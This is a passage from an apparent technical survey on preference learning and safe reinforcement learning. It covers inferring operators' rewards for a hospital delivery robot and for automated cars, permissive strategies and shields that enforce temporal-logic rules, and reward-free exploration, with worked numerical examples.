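Operators can also be wrong about what they think they know. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove a 9.6-mile track in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four automated cars. One car copied the student's own driving, smoothed to remove telltale jitter. Of the other three, one copied another student's driving, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. The students did not know that their own style was included. Depending on the task, 80%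 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One student said that the car left more room than they would have, although it was reproducing exactly what that student had done.

Car makers often avoid the problem by offering a few settings. Hasenjäger, Heckmann and Wersing (2020), in *A Survey of Personalization for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, note that these settings give drivers a feeling of control but take their attention and limit them to options they can understand intuitively. The alternative is to infer drivers' preferences from their behavior.

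### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the operator who wants quiet steers the robot herself for one night and always takes the service corridor. Let *c* be the amount she subtracts per step in the ward corridor. The ward route earns her (24 − 4*c*)/6 per step and the service route earns her 3, so her choice shows only that *c* is at least 1.5; it could be 2 or 10.

The difference matters once a broken lift closes the service corridor. If *c* = 2, delivering through the ward corridor still earns 2.7 per step, so the robot should keep delivering, but if *c* = 10, it earns −2.7 and the robot should stay on its dock. A learner could not tell these values apart by watching her while the lift works, even for a thousand nights.

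Other ambiguities remain even if the learner sees the operator behave in every situation. Doubling all her rewards or adding potential-based shaping changes none of her choices. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good.

All this assumes that the operator acts in her own best interest. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it, and that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. A driver who follows the car ahead closely may like a small gap, or may prefer a larger one and fail to keep it. To choose between these explanations, the learner needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, or a different kind of evidence.

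### What each kind of feedback reveals

The most direct feedback is a number after every step. Unlike the operator's choice of route, these numbers show how bad the operator considers a corridor step relative to a handover. But in Wen and colleagues' setup, the robot receives a reward only for a step it has taken, so it must disturb the patients to find out that the operator minds.

Learning from an operator's numerical ratings also takes a great many ratings. In Wen and colleagues' simulation of two robots on a grid, where a program computed the rewards, learning took 90,000 iterations on a 3-by-3 grid and 15.6 million on a 10-by-10 grid. A person giving one rating per second without a break would need 25 hours for the smaller grid and about six months for the larger one.

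An operator can give demonstrations without supplying any numbers. She takes the controls, and the learner looks for a reward that would explain her actions. This works when she can do what she wants the robot to do. Hasenjäger and colleagues point out that personalised driver assistance is usually based on the tacit assumption that people are most comfortable with a driving style like their own. Basu and colleagues found evidence against this assumption, and concluded that people can easily demonstrate how they drive but perhaps not how they want to be driven.

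Comparisons ask less of the operator, who watches two runs and says which she prefers. The usual way to turn her answers into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, use as one of their baselines. It assumes that she chooses run A over run B with probability

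P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The learner picks the reward R that makes the operator's recorded answers most probable. When two runs have equal rewards, the probability that she prefers either one is 50%. The probability that she prefers the higher-reward run is 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every run's reward doesn't change them.

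In this model, the learner infers how strong the operator's preference is from how consistently she answers. If she chooses the service corridor in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the reward gap is about 1. If she chooses it every time, the data set no upper limit on the gap, because a larger gap always makes her answers more probable. The learner therefore can't distinguish strong preferences from careful answers. An operator who has a strong preference but answers while distracted will look almost indifferent.

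### Corrections

An operator can also let the robot work and step in when she dislikes what it does. Suppose she stops the robot halfway along the ward corridor and sends it round by the service corridor. Learning algorithms usually treat the new route as better than the one it replaced. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also uses the moment when a person steps in.

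Wang's data are 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down. Each correction produces two sets of comparisons:

- After the intervention, the corrected movement is better than the movement the robot had planned, at each of 30 matching points along the way.
- Before the intervention, each moment is worse than the one before it, because the person's dissatisfaction was presumably growing.

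A variant of the second rule lets the robot's performance improve up to an unknown peak before it declines. A small neural network uses each set of comparisons to learn a value for every state, with a model closely related to Bradley-Terry.

Nobody can observe a person's values directly, so Wang tested the learned values on two other tasks. The first was to infer where the arm was supposed to go. The point-by-point comparisons from after the intervention were the best single source for this, and a weighted sum of the same features did far worse than the neural network, with an error score of 1.57 against 0.07. The second task was to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The comparisons from before the intervention did better on this task, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. A model that kept both sets of values performed well on both tasks, but not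 significantly better than the best single source on either.

The timing of a person's intervention and the way she intervenes therefore seem to carry different information. How much of that information is about the person is less clear. During training, the model also received the true goal of each task, so its success at inferring goals doesn't show that corrections alone would have been enough. Wang did not use the learned values to control a robot.

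It is also unclear what it means when the operator doesn't correct the robot. If she lets it finish its trip along the ward corridor, she may approve of the route, or she may be on the telephone and not watching. When she does correct the robot, she shows only that her route is better than the robot's from that point on. She might have liked another route even more.

### How much operators differ

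Karagulle and colleagues cite surveys of drivers as evidence that comfort preferences vary. They also cite a simulator study by Basu and colleagues as evidence that people tend to want an automated car to drive differently from how they drive themselves.

There is fairly good evidence that people do not want a copy of their own driving. In Basu and colleagues' study, 9 of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and on average the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test treated about sixty choices by these students as independent observations. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks when each was tested separately, and on one of the other two, the students' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving.

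Later studies also suggest that people do not necessarily prefer a car that drives as they do. *Comfort in automated driving* (2018) reports that braking that mirrored manual driving was the least popular in direct comparison. In the simulator study in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people experienced four styles, including a copy of their own, in two kinds of weather. They tended to prefer a more passive style, and the results did not confirm that people like a car that mimics them.

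However, these results mostly show people agreeing with one another. If nearly everyone wants to be driven more gently than they drive, one gentle setting could suit most of them. Bellem's thesis supports this reading, since her participants' general preferences did not seem to depend on personality, although people with certain traits were less particular about driving style.

*Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* provides better evidence of lasting differences. People reported their discomfort on a handset during automated drives, and their average ratings were highly correlated over time (between 0.62 and 0.82), so those who felt uneasy at first tended to feel uneasy later. Initial trust in automation was the most important personal factor. But a nervous passenger may find every driving style less comfortable than a relaxed passenger does and still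 rank the styles in the same order, in which case the same style would be best for both.

The evidence that people's preferences change with the situation is at least as strong. In Basu and colleagues' study, the gap between people's own driving style and the one they preferred depended on the task. In the 2024 simulator study, weather and oncoming traffic substantially affected comfort. The two hospital units that Mutlu and Forlizzi studied seem to fit this pattern too, since the unit that hardly tolerated its delivery robot was the one whose work the robot interrupted.

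### One reward for several operators

According to Hasenjäger and colleagues, most driver models represent the average driver. An average can be a poor guide even when everybody's reward is known exactly. Suppose two operators want speed and one wants quiet, and the robot must choose between the ward corridor and the service corridor. Their average rewards per step are the ones worked out earlier for the toy hospital:

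| | Ward corridor | Service corridor |
|---|---|---|
| First operator (speed) | 4 | 3 |
| Second operator (speed) | 4 | 3 |
| Third operator (quiet) | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2.7 | 3 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the service corridor, which only one of the three operators prefers. This may be the right decision, since the third operator would lose 3 per step in the ward corridor, while the others would lose only 1 each in the service corridor. But this comparison is valid only if all three measure their rewards in the same unit. If the first operator expressed the same preferences in numbers ten times as large, the averages would be 14.7 and 12, and the robot would take the ward corridor. Nobody can tell from her choices which unit is correct, because she would make the same choices if all her rewards were multiplied by ten.

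Comparisons avoid the need for a common unit, but pooling them across operators can produce a reward that describes none of them. Suppose each operator answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the numbers in the table. The first two choose the ward corridor 73% of the time and the third chooses it 5% of the time. If a learner pools equal numbers of answers from all three without recording who gave them, the ward corridor wins 50.3% of the comparisons. The fitted reward gap is about 0.01, which describes an operator who hardly cares which route the robot takes.

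Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what ordinary preference learning does in general when the data hide such differences. It ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry model is fitted. If *p*(a, b) is the share of answers that favour a over b, the most probable rewards satisfy, for every option a,

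Σ_b P(a over b) = Σ_b *p*(a, b)

The left side is the number of wins per round of comparisons that the model predicts for option a, and the right side is the number option a actually had. The predicted number rises with R(a), so an option with more wins gets a higher reward. This holds when operators compare every pair equally often and the model can give each option its own reward.

With two options and consistent answers, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With more, it may not. Let the robot also stay parked or use the service corridor at half speed, and let the third operator dislike noise slightly more than before, so that she would rather have no deliveries than noisy ones. The rankings are now:

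- The two operators who want speed: ward corridor, service corridor, service corridor at half speed, parked.
- The operator who wants quiet: service corridor, service corridor at half speed, parked, ward corridor.

The ward corridor beats three options for each of the first two operators and none for the third, which makes six wins. The service corridor beats two options for each of the first two operators and three for the third, which makes seven. The learner therefore gives the service corridor the highest reward, although two of the three operators still prefer the ward corridor. The result changed because the engineer added two options that no operator ranks first, even though no operator's opinion of the two corridors changed.

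Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution for the ward corridor would be a sign to the engineer that the answers depend on something missing from the data, such as who was on shift. But the robot could not use it to determine what the person now on shift wants.

### A reward for each operator

If each answer is labelled with the operator who gave it, the learner can fit a separate reward to each operator, but each operator then has to answer many questions. Karagulle and colleagues fitted separate models for eight people and report that even fifty comparisons between simulations could be overwhelming. If an operator has to watch two real three-minute deliveries for each comparison, fifty comparisons take five hours.

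Sorting people into groups can reduce the amount of data needed from each person. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and Hasenjäger and colleagues describe versions of it that assign each driver to one of three profiles. A new driver then only has to provide enough data to identify the right profile, but a driver who fits none of them gets the wrong one.

Research on language models has produced a more flexible method. Its starting assumption is that everyone's reward mixes the same few components in different proportions:

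Rᵢ(run) = wᵢ₁φ₁(run) + wᵢ₂φ₂(run) + …

The learner works out the shared components φ from many people's comparisons, so for a new person *i* it has to estimate only the weights w. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) needed about ten answers from each new user. Human judges preferred the personalised replies to the default replies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o 67% of the time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. This design clearly outperformed the alternatives when people in the training data disagreed a lot, and otherwise performed about as well.

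Ten answers are enough to model a new person only because the shared components were already learned from many other people's answers. A hospital with five operators has no such pool, and comparing two deliveries takes longer than comparing two paragraphs. The shared components also limit what the robot can learn about a new operator. If nobody in the pool minded two noisy trips in a row, no mixture of the components will represent an operator who does.

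Wang's results suggest that some of what a model learns from one group of people applies to others without new data. When the test set contained only people whose corrections the model had never seen, the version that combined both kinds of comparison did not do significantly worse on either task. This is encouraging for a robot that meets a new operator, but personal preference matters little in picking up an object and putting it in the right place. The test is better evidence of how people correct a robot that is going to the wrong place than of whether they would choose the same corridor.

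Even a separate reward for each operator does not capture changes in what that operator wants. She may care about speed during the afternoon round and about quiet at three in the morning. Unless the time of day is one of the features, the learner will average her two preferences, just as it averaged those of different operators.

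## Fixing the allowed actions first, then learning the reward

An engineer can settle everything that does not depend on the operator's reward, even if nobody can model that reward in advance. Wen and colleagues proposed doing this in two stages. First, a program uses the specification to work out which actions the robot may take in each situation, and removes the rest. The robot then learns the operator's reward by trial and error among the remaining actions, so it satisfies the specification even when it chooses actions that earn little reward.

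### A game against the surroundings

Wen and colleagues replace the MDP with a two-player game between the robot and everything it does not control, such as staff, beds and doors. The game has finitely many states, and each state belongs to the player whose turn it is. Every move leads to exactly one next state, so there are no probabilities. A strategy for the robot is winning if every resulting run satisfies the formula, whatever the other player does.

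This model treats rare accidents as moves by an opponent. The opponent can make the robot slide at any time on the slippery patch by the stairwell door, so a winning strategy never takes the robot there, whether the chance of a slide is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The engineer does not have to estimate any probabilities, but the robot will avoid every risk of violating the specification.

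The reward is also scored pessimistically, with each strategy given the lowest discounted reward that the other player can force. Suppose a porter leaves a bed across the ward corridor one night a year. In the worst case, the bed is there on every trip, so the service corridor ranks higher even for the operator who wants speed, although the ward corridor would serve her better on the other 364 nights. Wen and colleagues note that their procedure also works with other scores, provided a learning algorithm can find an optimal deterministic strategy for them. An engineer could therefore keep the strict treatment of the rule and use an ordinary average for the reward.

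### Computing the allowed actions

A permissive strategy gives the robot a set of allowed actions in each situation instead of just one. Wen and colleagues define it as a strategy that wins whichever allowed actions the robot picks and that includes every memoryless winning strategy, meaning one whose choices depend only on the current state. A maximally permissive strategy includes all winning strategies, with or without memory.

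For a safety rule, a program can find the maximally permissive strategy by working backwards from the violations:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if it is the other player's turn and at least one move leads to a lost state. If it is the robot's turn, mark the state as lost only if all moves lead to lost states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

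In every state that is left, the robot may take any action that does not lead to a lost state.

Suppose the slippery patch is in the second half of the ward corridor. The program marks the stairwell as unsafe first and then the patch, since the other player can make the robot slide from there. The first half of the corridor remains safe because the robot can stop or turn round in it. So the robot may enter the corridor but may not go on to the second half. If it could neither stop nor turn round, the first half would also be unsafe, and the program would forbid the robot from turning into the corridor at the dock.

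*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the classical result that this strategy is unique, needs no memory, and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Wen and colleagues give a similar linear-time result for formulas of the form φ₀ ∧ G φ₁, where φ₀ and φ₁ refer only to the current step and the next one. "Never enter the stairwell" has this form. For general LTL formulas, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

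Maximally permissive strategies exist for exactly the "reactive safety" properties, a class that Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) showed in *Reactive Safety* to be strictly larger than ordinary safety. A formula belongs to this class if it is equivalent to some safety formula given the moves available in the game. For example, a robot that cannot stop on a rail loop passing the dock keeps returning to the dock as long as it never turns off onto a siding. For this robot, the docking rule is equivalent to "never enter the siding". The hospital robot can stand still anywhere, so for it the docking rule remains a true liveness property.

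### Learning among the remaining actions

The program now deletes every forbidden move from the game. If the permissive strategy uses memory, such as a count of steps since the last docking, the program adds it to the state. Every strategy in the pruned game is winning, even one that picks actions at random. The robot can therefore explore from the start without entering the stairwell. A learner that relies on penalties would have to enter the stairwell to discover that it is penalized.

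To learn the reward, Wen and colleagues use maximin Q-learning, a variant of a standard algorithm. The learner stores a number Q(*s*, *a*) for each state and action, which estimates the worst-case discounted reward from taking *a* in *s* and choosing well afterwards. For players who take turns, the update after receiving a reward *r* can be written as

Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ min_b max_a′ Q(*s*_b, *a′*)]

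Here *s*_b is the state after the other player replies with move *b*, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose Q is currently 10, *r* is 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot's best next value is 30 if the porter leaves the corridor free and 20 if he blocks it. The update uses the smaller value, so the new estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.

Wen and colleagues prove that, for formulas of the form φ₀ ∧ G φ₁, the resulting strategy satisfies the formula and has the highest worst-case reward of all strategies that do. This follows because the pruned game contains exactly the winning strategies, and maximin Q-learning converges to the best of them. Convergence requires the robot to keep trying every allowed action in every state. The robot obeys the formula from the first step but reaches the highest worst-case reward only in the limit.

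The proof doesn't depend on what the operator likes, so the theorem holds even if the reward is arbitrarily complicated and impossible to guess ahead of time. But the reward must be a function of the current state and action. This excludes an operator who objects only to two noisy trips in a row, unless the state includes the previous route. Rewards must also be non-negative, which doesn't limit the theorem for discounted reward on endless runs, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best strategy unchanged.

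### Why "eventually" may have no best strategy

For rules outside this class, there may be no best strategy to learn, as with the operator who rewards waiting at the nurses' station. Wen and colleagues show this with a game with two states and no opponent. In the first state, the robot can stay or leave, and either action earns 10. Leaving takes it to the second state, where it remains forever and earns nothing. The robot must eventually reach the second state to satisfy the specification.

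With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that delays *k* steps before leaving earns

10 + 10 × 0.9 + … + 10 × 0.9ᵏ = 100(1 − 0.9ᵏ⁺¹)

Leaving at once earns 10, leaving after one delay earns 19, after twenty delays 89.1, and after fifty 99.5. The total approaches 100 as the delays increase, but only delaying forever, which breaks the rule, would earn exactly 100.

So no strategy is optimal, even with the infinite memory that Wen and colleagues conclude an optimal strategy would need. Any deterministic strategy that obeys the rule leaves after some number of delays, and leaving one step later earns more. Choosing the number of delays at random does not help, because an average of totals below 100 is also below 100.

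The same game shows why a maximally permissive strategy need not exist. Such a strategy would have to allow another delay after any number of earlier ones, since each delay is part of some winning strategy. But then it would also allow the robot to delay forever.

Ordinary permissive strategies exist in this game, but they can give up most of the reward. The only memoryless winning strategy is to leave at once, so a strategy that allows nothing else is permissive, but it limits the operator's reward to 10. A strategy that also allows one delay is permissive too, and it raises the limit to 19. Winning strategies can earn as close to 100 as the operator likes. When no maximally permissive strategy is available, the method still guarantees that the robot obeys the rule, but the robot may miss a large part of the reward.

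### The grid-world experiments

Wen and colleagues tested the method in 2015 on a laptop, with two robots taking turns on a square grid. The controlled robot could move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was, and it had to avoid collisions. The other robot had to move to a neighbouring cell on each turn. The reward, which the learner did not know in advance, was 1 whenever the controlled robot's move left the two robots diagonal to each other. The discount factor was 0.9.

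On the 4-by-4 grid, the learned values converged to 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. A robot that needs at least *k* steps to reach a diagonal position can earn at most 0.9ᵏ/(1 − 0.9), which gives these numbers for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The learned strategy was therefore optimal, as the theorem predicts.

Larger grids took much longer:

| Grid | States on the robot's turn | Computing allowed actions (s) | Learning (s) | Learning iterations |
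|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 72 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90,000 |
| 4 × 4 | 240 | 0.2 | 16 | 320,000 |
| 6 × 6 | 1,260 | 19 | 89 | 1.8 million |
| 8 × 8 | 4,032 | 30 | 306 | 6.1 million |
| 10 × 10 | 9,900 | 300 | 772 | 15.6 million |

On every grid, learning took longer than computing the allowed actions, but the time to compute the allowed actions grew faster with grid size. It rose 3,000-fold from the smallest grid to the largest, compared with 180-fold for learning.

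In another experiment, they added a liveness rule: the controlled robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners, provided the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. It could have followed the best strategy from the first experiment for an arbitrarily long time before each visit, so the achievable reward was almost the same. The learned reward was still lower because the permissive strategy excluded some winning strategies.

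They also tried replacing liveness with a deadline, which turns the rule into a safety property. On a 3-by-3 grid, the robot had to keep visiting one of two cells, and they limited the number of moves between visits. The maximum possible reward was 10.

| Limit on moves between visits | Learned reward | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary permissive strategy) | 5.74 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 190,000 |
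| 6 | 8.87 | 330,000 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 550,000 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 830,000 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 1.72 million |
| 20 | 9.86 | 5.34 million |

Even the tightest deadline earned a higher reward than the ordinary permissive strategy for the original rule, with slightly fewer iterations. Loosening the deadline brought the reward closer to 10 but required many more iterations. Going from 14 moves to 20 added 0.16 to the reward and tripled the number of iterations. One reason is that the state now includes the number of moves since the last visit, so a longer deadline means more states to learn about.

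A deadline can also favour one operator over another. In the toy hospital without the slippery patch, suppose the robot must dock at least once every *n* moves. It may also go out by one corridor and come back by the other, which takes seven moves. The highest average rewards per step are then:

| Deadline *n* | Operator who wants speed | Operator who wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 0 | 0 |
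| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 8 or more | 4 | 3 |

An engineer who tested a six-move deadline only with the first operator would see no loss, even though that deadline makes the robot useless to the second. Since the engineer doesn't know future operators' rewards, the safer choice is the longest deadline that the hospital can accept and the learner can handle.

### Enforcing a visit without a deadline

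More recent methods can enforce liveness without a fixed deadline. They use strategy templates, which *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) constructs for a class of games that covers all of LTL. A template consists of three kinds of conditions on the robot's moves:

- The robot must never take certain moves.
- It may take certain other moves only finitely often.
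- If it keeps returning to states that offer a move from a certain group, it must take some move from that group again and again.

The two-state example needs only one condition of the third kind, whose group contains a single move, leaving. This template includes every winning strategy, however long the robot waits before leaving, because it restricts the infinite run as a whole instead of listing the actions allowed at each step. But the robot still has to decide at each step whether to wait.

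*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a shield that adjusts the robot's action probabilities as the robot runs. The shield counts how often the robot has passed up a required move. It adds this count, multiplied by an enforcement parameter *g*, to the move's weight, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold and rescales again.

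Suppose a learned policy for the two-state example waits with probability 0.99 and leaves with probability 0.01. With *g* = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.1, the shield blocks leaving for the first hundred turns because its probability is below the threshold. After about 980 turns of waiting, the two actions are equally likely, and after 8,900 turns the shield blocks waiting. The robot is certain to leave eventually and earns more than 99.99.

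Anand and colleagues prove that if the robot can satisfy the formula from every state, then for any positive margin, some choice of *g* and threshold keeps the shielded policy's discounted reward within that margin of the original policy's. This is compatible with the counterexample, where winning strategies come arbitrarily close to 100 without reaching it. For average reward, their theorems need stronger conditions, including that the robot can reach every state from every other.

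A robot that waits 8,900 turns before a required visit satisfies the formula, but few hospitals would accept such a delay. A larger *g* makes the visit happen sooner but lowers the reward somewhat. Anand and colleagues studied this trade-off on 383 random grids, using a robot that had learned to maximise average reward without being given the required visits. They compared the shield with a policy that acted at random slightly more often. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the required region much more frequently. They could not compare the shield with the two closest earlier methods because those tools were not accessible.

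This shield works on a policy that has already finished learning, so an engineer who also needs protection during learning has to restrict the actions then too. For rules with time limits, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce signal temporal logic tasks throughout learning. Their method limits the robot's control inputs with barrier functions, which keep its state inside a set from which it can still complete the task. In simulations, they also applied it to tasks in which the robot had to visit moving targets whose paths it did not know.

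### When the operator changes

In Wen and colleagues' method, the allowed actions don't depend on the reward, so when one operator takes over from another, the robot can keep the pruned game and its guarantee but has to learn the reward again. On the 10-by-10 grid, reusing the allowed actions would save 300 of the 1,072 seconds of computing time. The robot would still need all 15.6 million learning iterations, each of which requires a reward from the new operator.

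Most of these iterations are unnecessary if the rewards are free of noise. The engineer already knows the game, so the only unknowns are the rewards, one number for each state and action. In the 10-by-10 grid, the robot has at most five actions in each of the 9,900 states where it is its turn, so there are at most 49,500 rewards to learn. Once the robot has seen each of them, a program can compute the best strategy without further learning. Maximin Q-learning uses more than 300 times as many iterations because it doesn't use what is already known about the game. At one rating per second, an operator could supply 49,500 ratings in under 14 hours instead of six months. She could rate simulated situations, so the robot would not have to reach each one physically.

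This shortcut requires a known environment. If the robot also has to learn how its surroundings behave, starting from nothing for each operator would be wasteful.

### Exploring before the reward is known

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, separate learning about the environment from learning what to do in it. In the exploration phase, the robot moves through an unknown MDP without receiving any reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a nearly optimal policy from these records alone. Their algorithm has four steps:

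1. For each state and time step, give the robot an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and let it learn policies for getting there.
2. Run these policies in random order, with a random action at the target state, and record the results.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
4. For each reward function that arrives, compute a policy with these estimates.

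The algorithm ignores any states that are almost impossible to reach, because they can hardly affect any policy's total reward. With high probability, the same records are enough for any number of reward functions, including ones that someone chooses after seeing the results for earlier ones.

The broad coverage requires more episodes. Let *S* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the length of an episode and ε the permitted loss of reward. Learning for a single known reward takes roughly *SAH*²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration needs at least about *S*²*AH*²/ε², which is *S* times as many. By this rough comparison, a hospital model with 20 states would need about 20 operators before exploring once took fewer episodes than learning separately for each.

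A smaller group of operators can require less exploration if their rewards do not depend on what happened during it. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) describes algorithms for *N* rewards fixed beforehand. The exploration they require grows with the logarithm of *N* and only in proportion to *S*. Five operators with settled preferences would therefore require little more exploration than one. This result would not cover an operator who changes her preferences after watching the robot.

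The planning phase also needs a complete reward function, which an operator cannot supply if she cannot write it down. Jin and colleagues point out that their results also hold when the robot observes the rewards during exploration, since it visits every important state and action often enough to learn them. But these rewards would be the ratings of whoever was present during exploration. A new operator would still have to rate the recorded steps, so reward-free exploration saves the robot time without saving the operator any.

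### Exploring under a constraint

A robot that explores by trying to reach every state will also try to reach the stairwell. Miryoosefi and Jin constrain only the planning phase, so their algorithm doesn't prevent this during exploration. After exploring, it finds a policy whose expected totals per episode, such as energy used or stairwell entries, lie within an allowed range, up to a small error. It repeatedly combines the totals into a single reward using a set of weights, computes a policy for that reward from the exploration data, and adjusts the weights to correct any violation. The final policy is one of the computed policies, chosen at random. The method also extends to two-player games.

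*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) applies a constraint during exploration as well. The robot starts with a baseline policy that the engineer knows is safe by some margin. It follows slightly randomised versions of this policy and uses the data to estimate the environment. It then considers only policies whose estimated cost, plus an allowance for uncertainty, stays below the limit, and follows the one it is least certain about. As the estimates improve, more policies qualify. The robot needs about as many episodes as it would without the constraint, apart from constant factors.

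Huang and colleagues guarantee "zero constraint violation" with high probability, but the constraint limits only the expected cost of each episode. If entering the stairwell has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the robot could enter it in an average of ten out of 1,000 exploration episodes without violating the constraint. The limit must be greater than zero, so the method cannot express "never enter the stairwell".

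In some environments, the robot has to measure what is safe as it goes. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) presents an algorithm for this case, also with two phases. The robot first explores within the area that its measurements have certified as safe, always heading for the point where safety is most uncertain. Once the uncertainty is low enough everywhere in this area, the robot stays there and pursues the reward. If the operator changes, only the second phase should need repeating, as long as safety does not depend on who the operator is.

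None of these exploration methods takes a temporal-logic formula as its constraint. An engineer who knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, could combine these methods with Wen and colleagues' first stage. A program would compute the allowed actions from the possible transitions, and the robot would then explore without a reward, using only those actions. The data could be reused for every later operator, and the robot would never enter the stairwell while collecting it. If every useful route carried some risk of a slide, however, the program would rule them all out, and the engineer would have to settle for a probabilistic guarantee.

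### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only moves that are included in the game. If a cleaner can push the robot sideways and the engineer left that move out, the program may allow the robot to stand next to an open stairwell door. Including every conceivable push also has a drawback, because each extra move for the other player can add lost states but never remove any.

Wen and colleagues also assume that the players take turns, but a robot and a nurse in a corridor move at the same time. In *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a robot on a small grid must enter a green cell while no other robot is in it. If the robot chooses its direction by a fixed rule, the other robot can always move to match it. If it chooses at random, it succeeds with probability one. They compute templates for whole sets of such randomised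 strategies. In a small experiment, the robot also estimated the other robot's habits and adjusted its own probabilities to reach the goal sooner, while staying within the template. This is somewhat less pessimistic than planning for the worst case, but it relies on the other robot's habits staying the same.

The labels must be correct too. If the robot's sensors misclassify the stairwell landing as the service corridor, the robot can take only allowed actions and still break the rule. In the grid experiments, the robot always had both robots' exact positions.

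Finally, the robot must receive the operator's reward. In the simulations, it received a reward after every step, but a nurse on a night shift will leave most steps unrated. Rewards in this setup cannot be negative, so zero is the worst possible rating. If the program records missing ratings as zero, the robot will learn to avoid whatever it does while she is busy. It would still obey the specification, but it would not be learning her preferences.

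## Shields when the environment is uncertain

Wen and colleagues remove the forbidden moves from a model before learning starts. An engineer can instead leave the learner unchanged and put a filter between it and the robot's motors. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced such a filter for reinforcement learning in 2018 and called it a shield. Two of them, Ehlers and Topcu, had earlier developed the two-stage method with Wen.

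### A filter for any learner

At each step, the learner proposes an action, and the shield checks it against a model of the environment. If the robot can still be guaranteed to obey the rule afterwards, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes one that passes this test. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls this a post-shield. A pre-shield instead gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so it works only with learning algorithms that accept such a list.

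A post-shield works with any algorithm but can distort what the robot learns. If the learner proposes the stairwell and the shield sends the robot along the service corridor instead, the learner may credit the stairwell with the reward for that delivery.

Neither kind of shield uses the reward, so the same shield can serve every operator. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define two properties that a shield should have:

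- It is safe if every policy obeys the specification once the shield has corrected it.
- It is permissive if it never changes a policy that already obeys the specification.

The classical shield has both properties when the rule is that the robot must never enter the stairwell. It therefore leaves every operator's best rule-abiding policy unchanged, and the engineer needs to know only which transitions are possible. But like Wen and colleagues' method, it blocks every action with even a tiny risk of breaking the rule, which may leave the robot with no useful route.

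### A limit on each step does not limit the total

A shield can handle uncertainty by tolerating a small risk per action. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, calculates the probability that the robot will ever break the rule if it takes a given action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold. If every action's probability exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

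Suppose the threshold is 1% and a step in the ward corridor has a 1% chance of ending in the stairwell. The shield allows the step because the robot could go straight back to its dock afterwards and stay there. If the robot takes another such step instead, the shield makes the same calculation again, without counting the risk already taken. After 100 such steps, the probability of at least one violation is

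1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep the total risk below 1% over 100 steps, the engineer would need a threshold of about 0.01% per step, and the total would still exceed 1% over a long enough run.

Pranger and Könighofer describe their shields as provably enforcing the chosen threshold, which is true of each decision but not of the whole run. They tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a grid where the robot could slip off a path into lava. The shielded robots earned high rewards early in training and still fell in, though rarely. The unshielded robot kept falling in throughout training.

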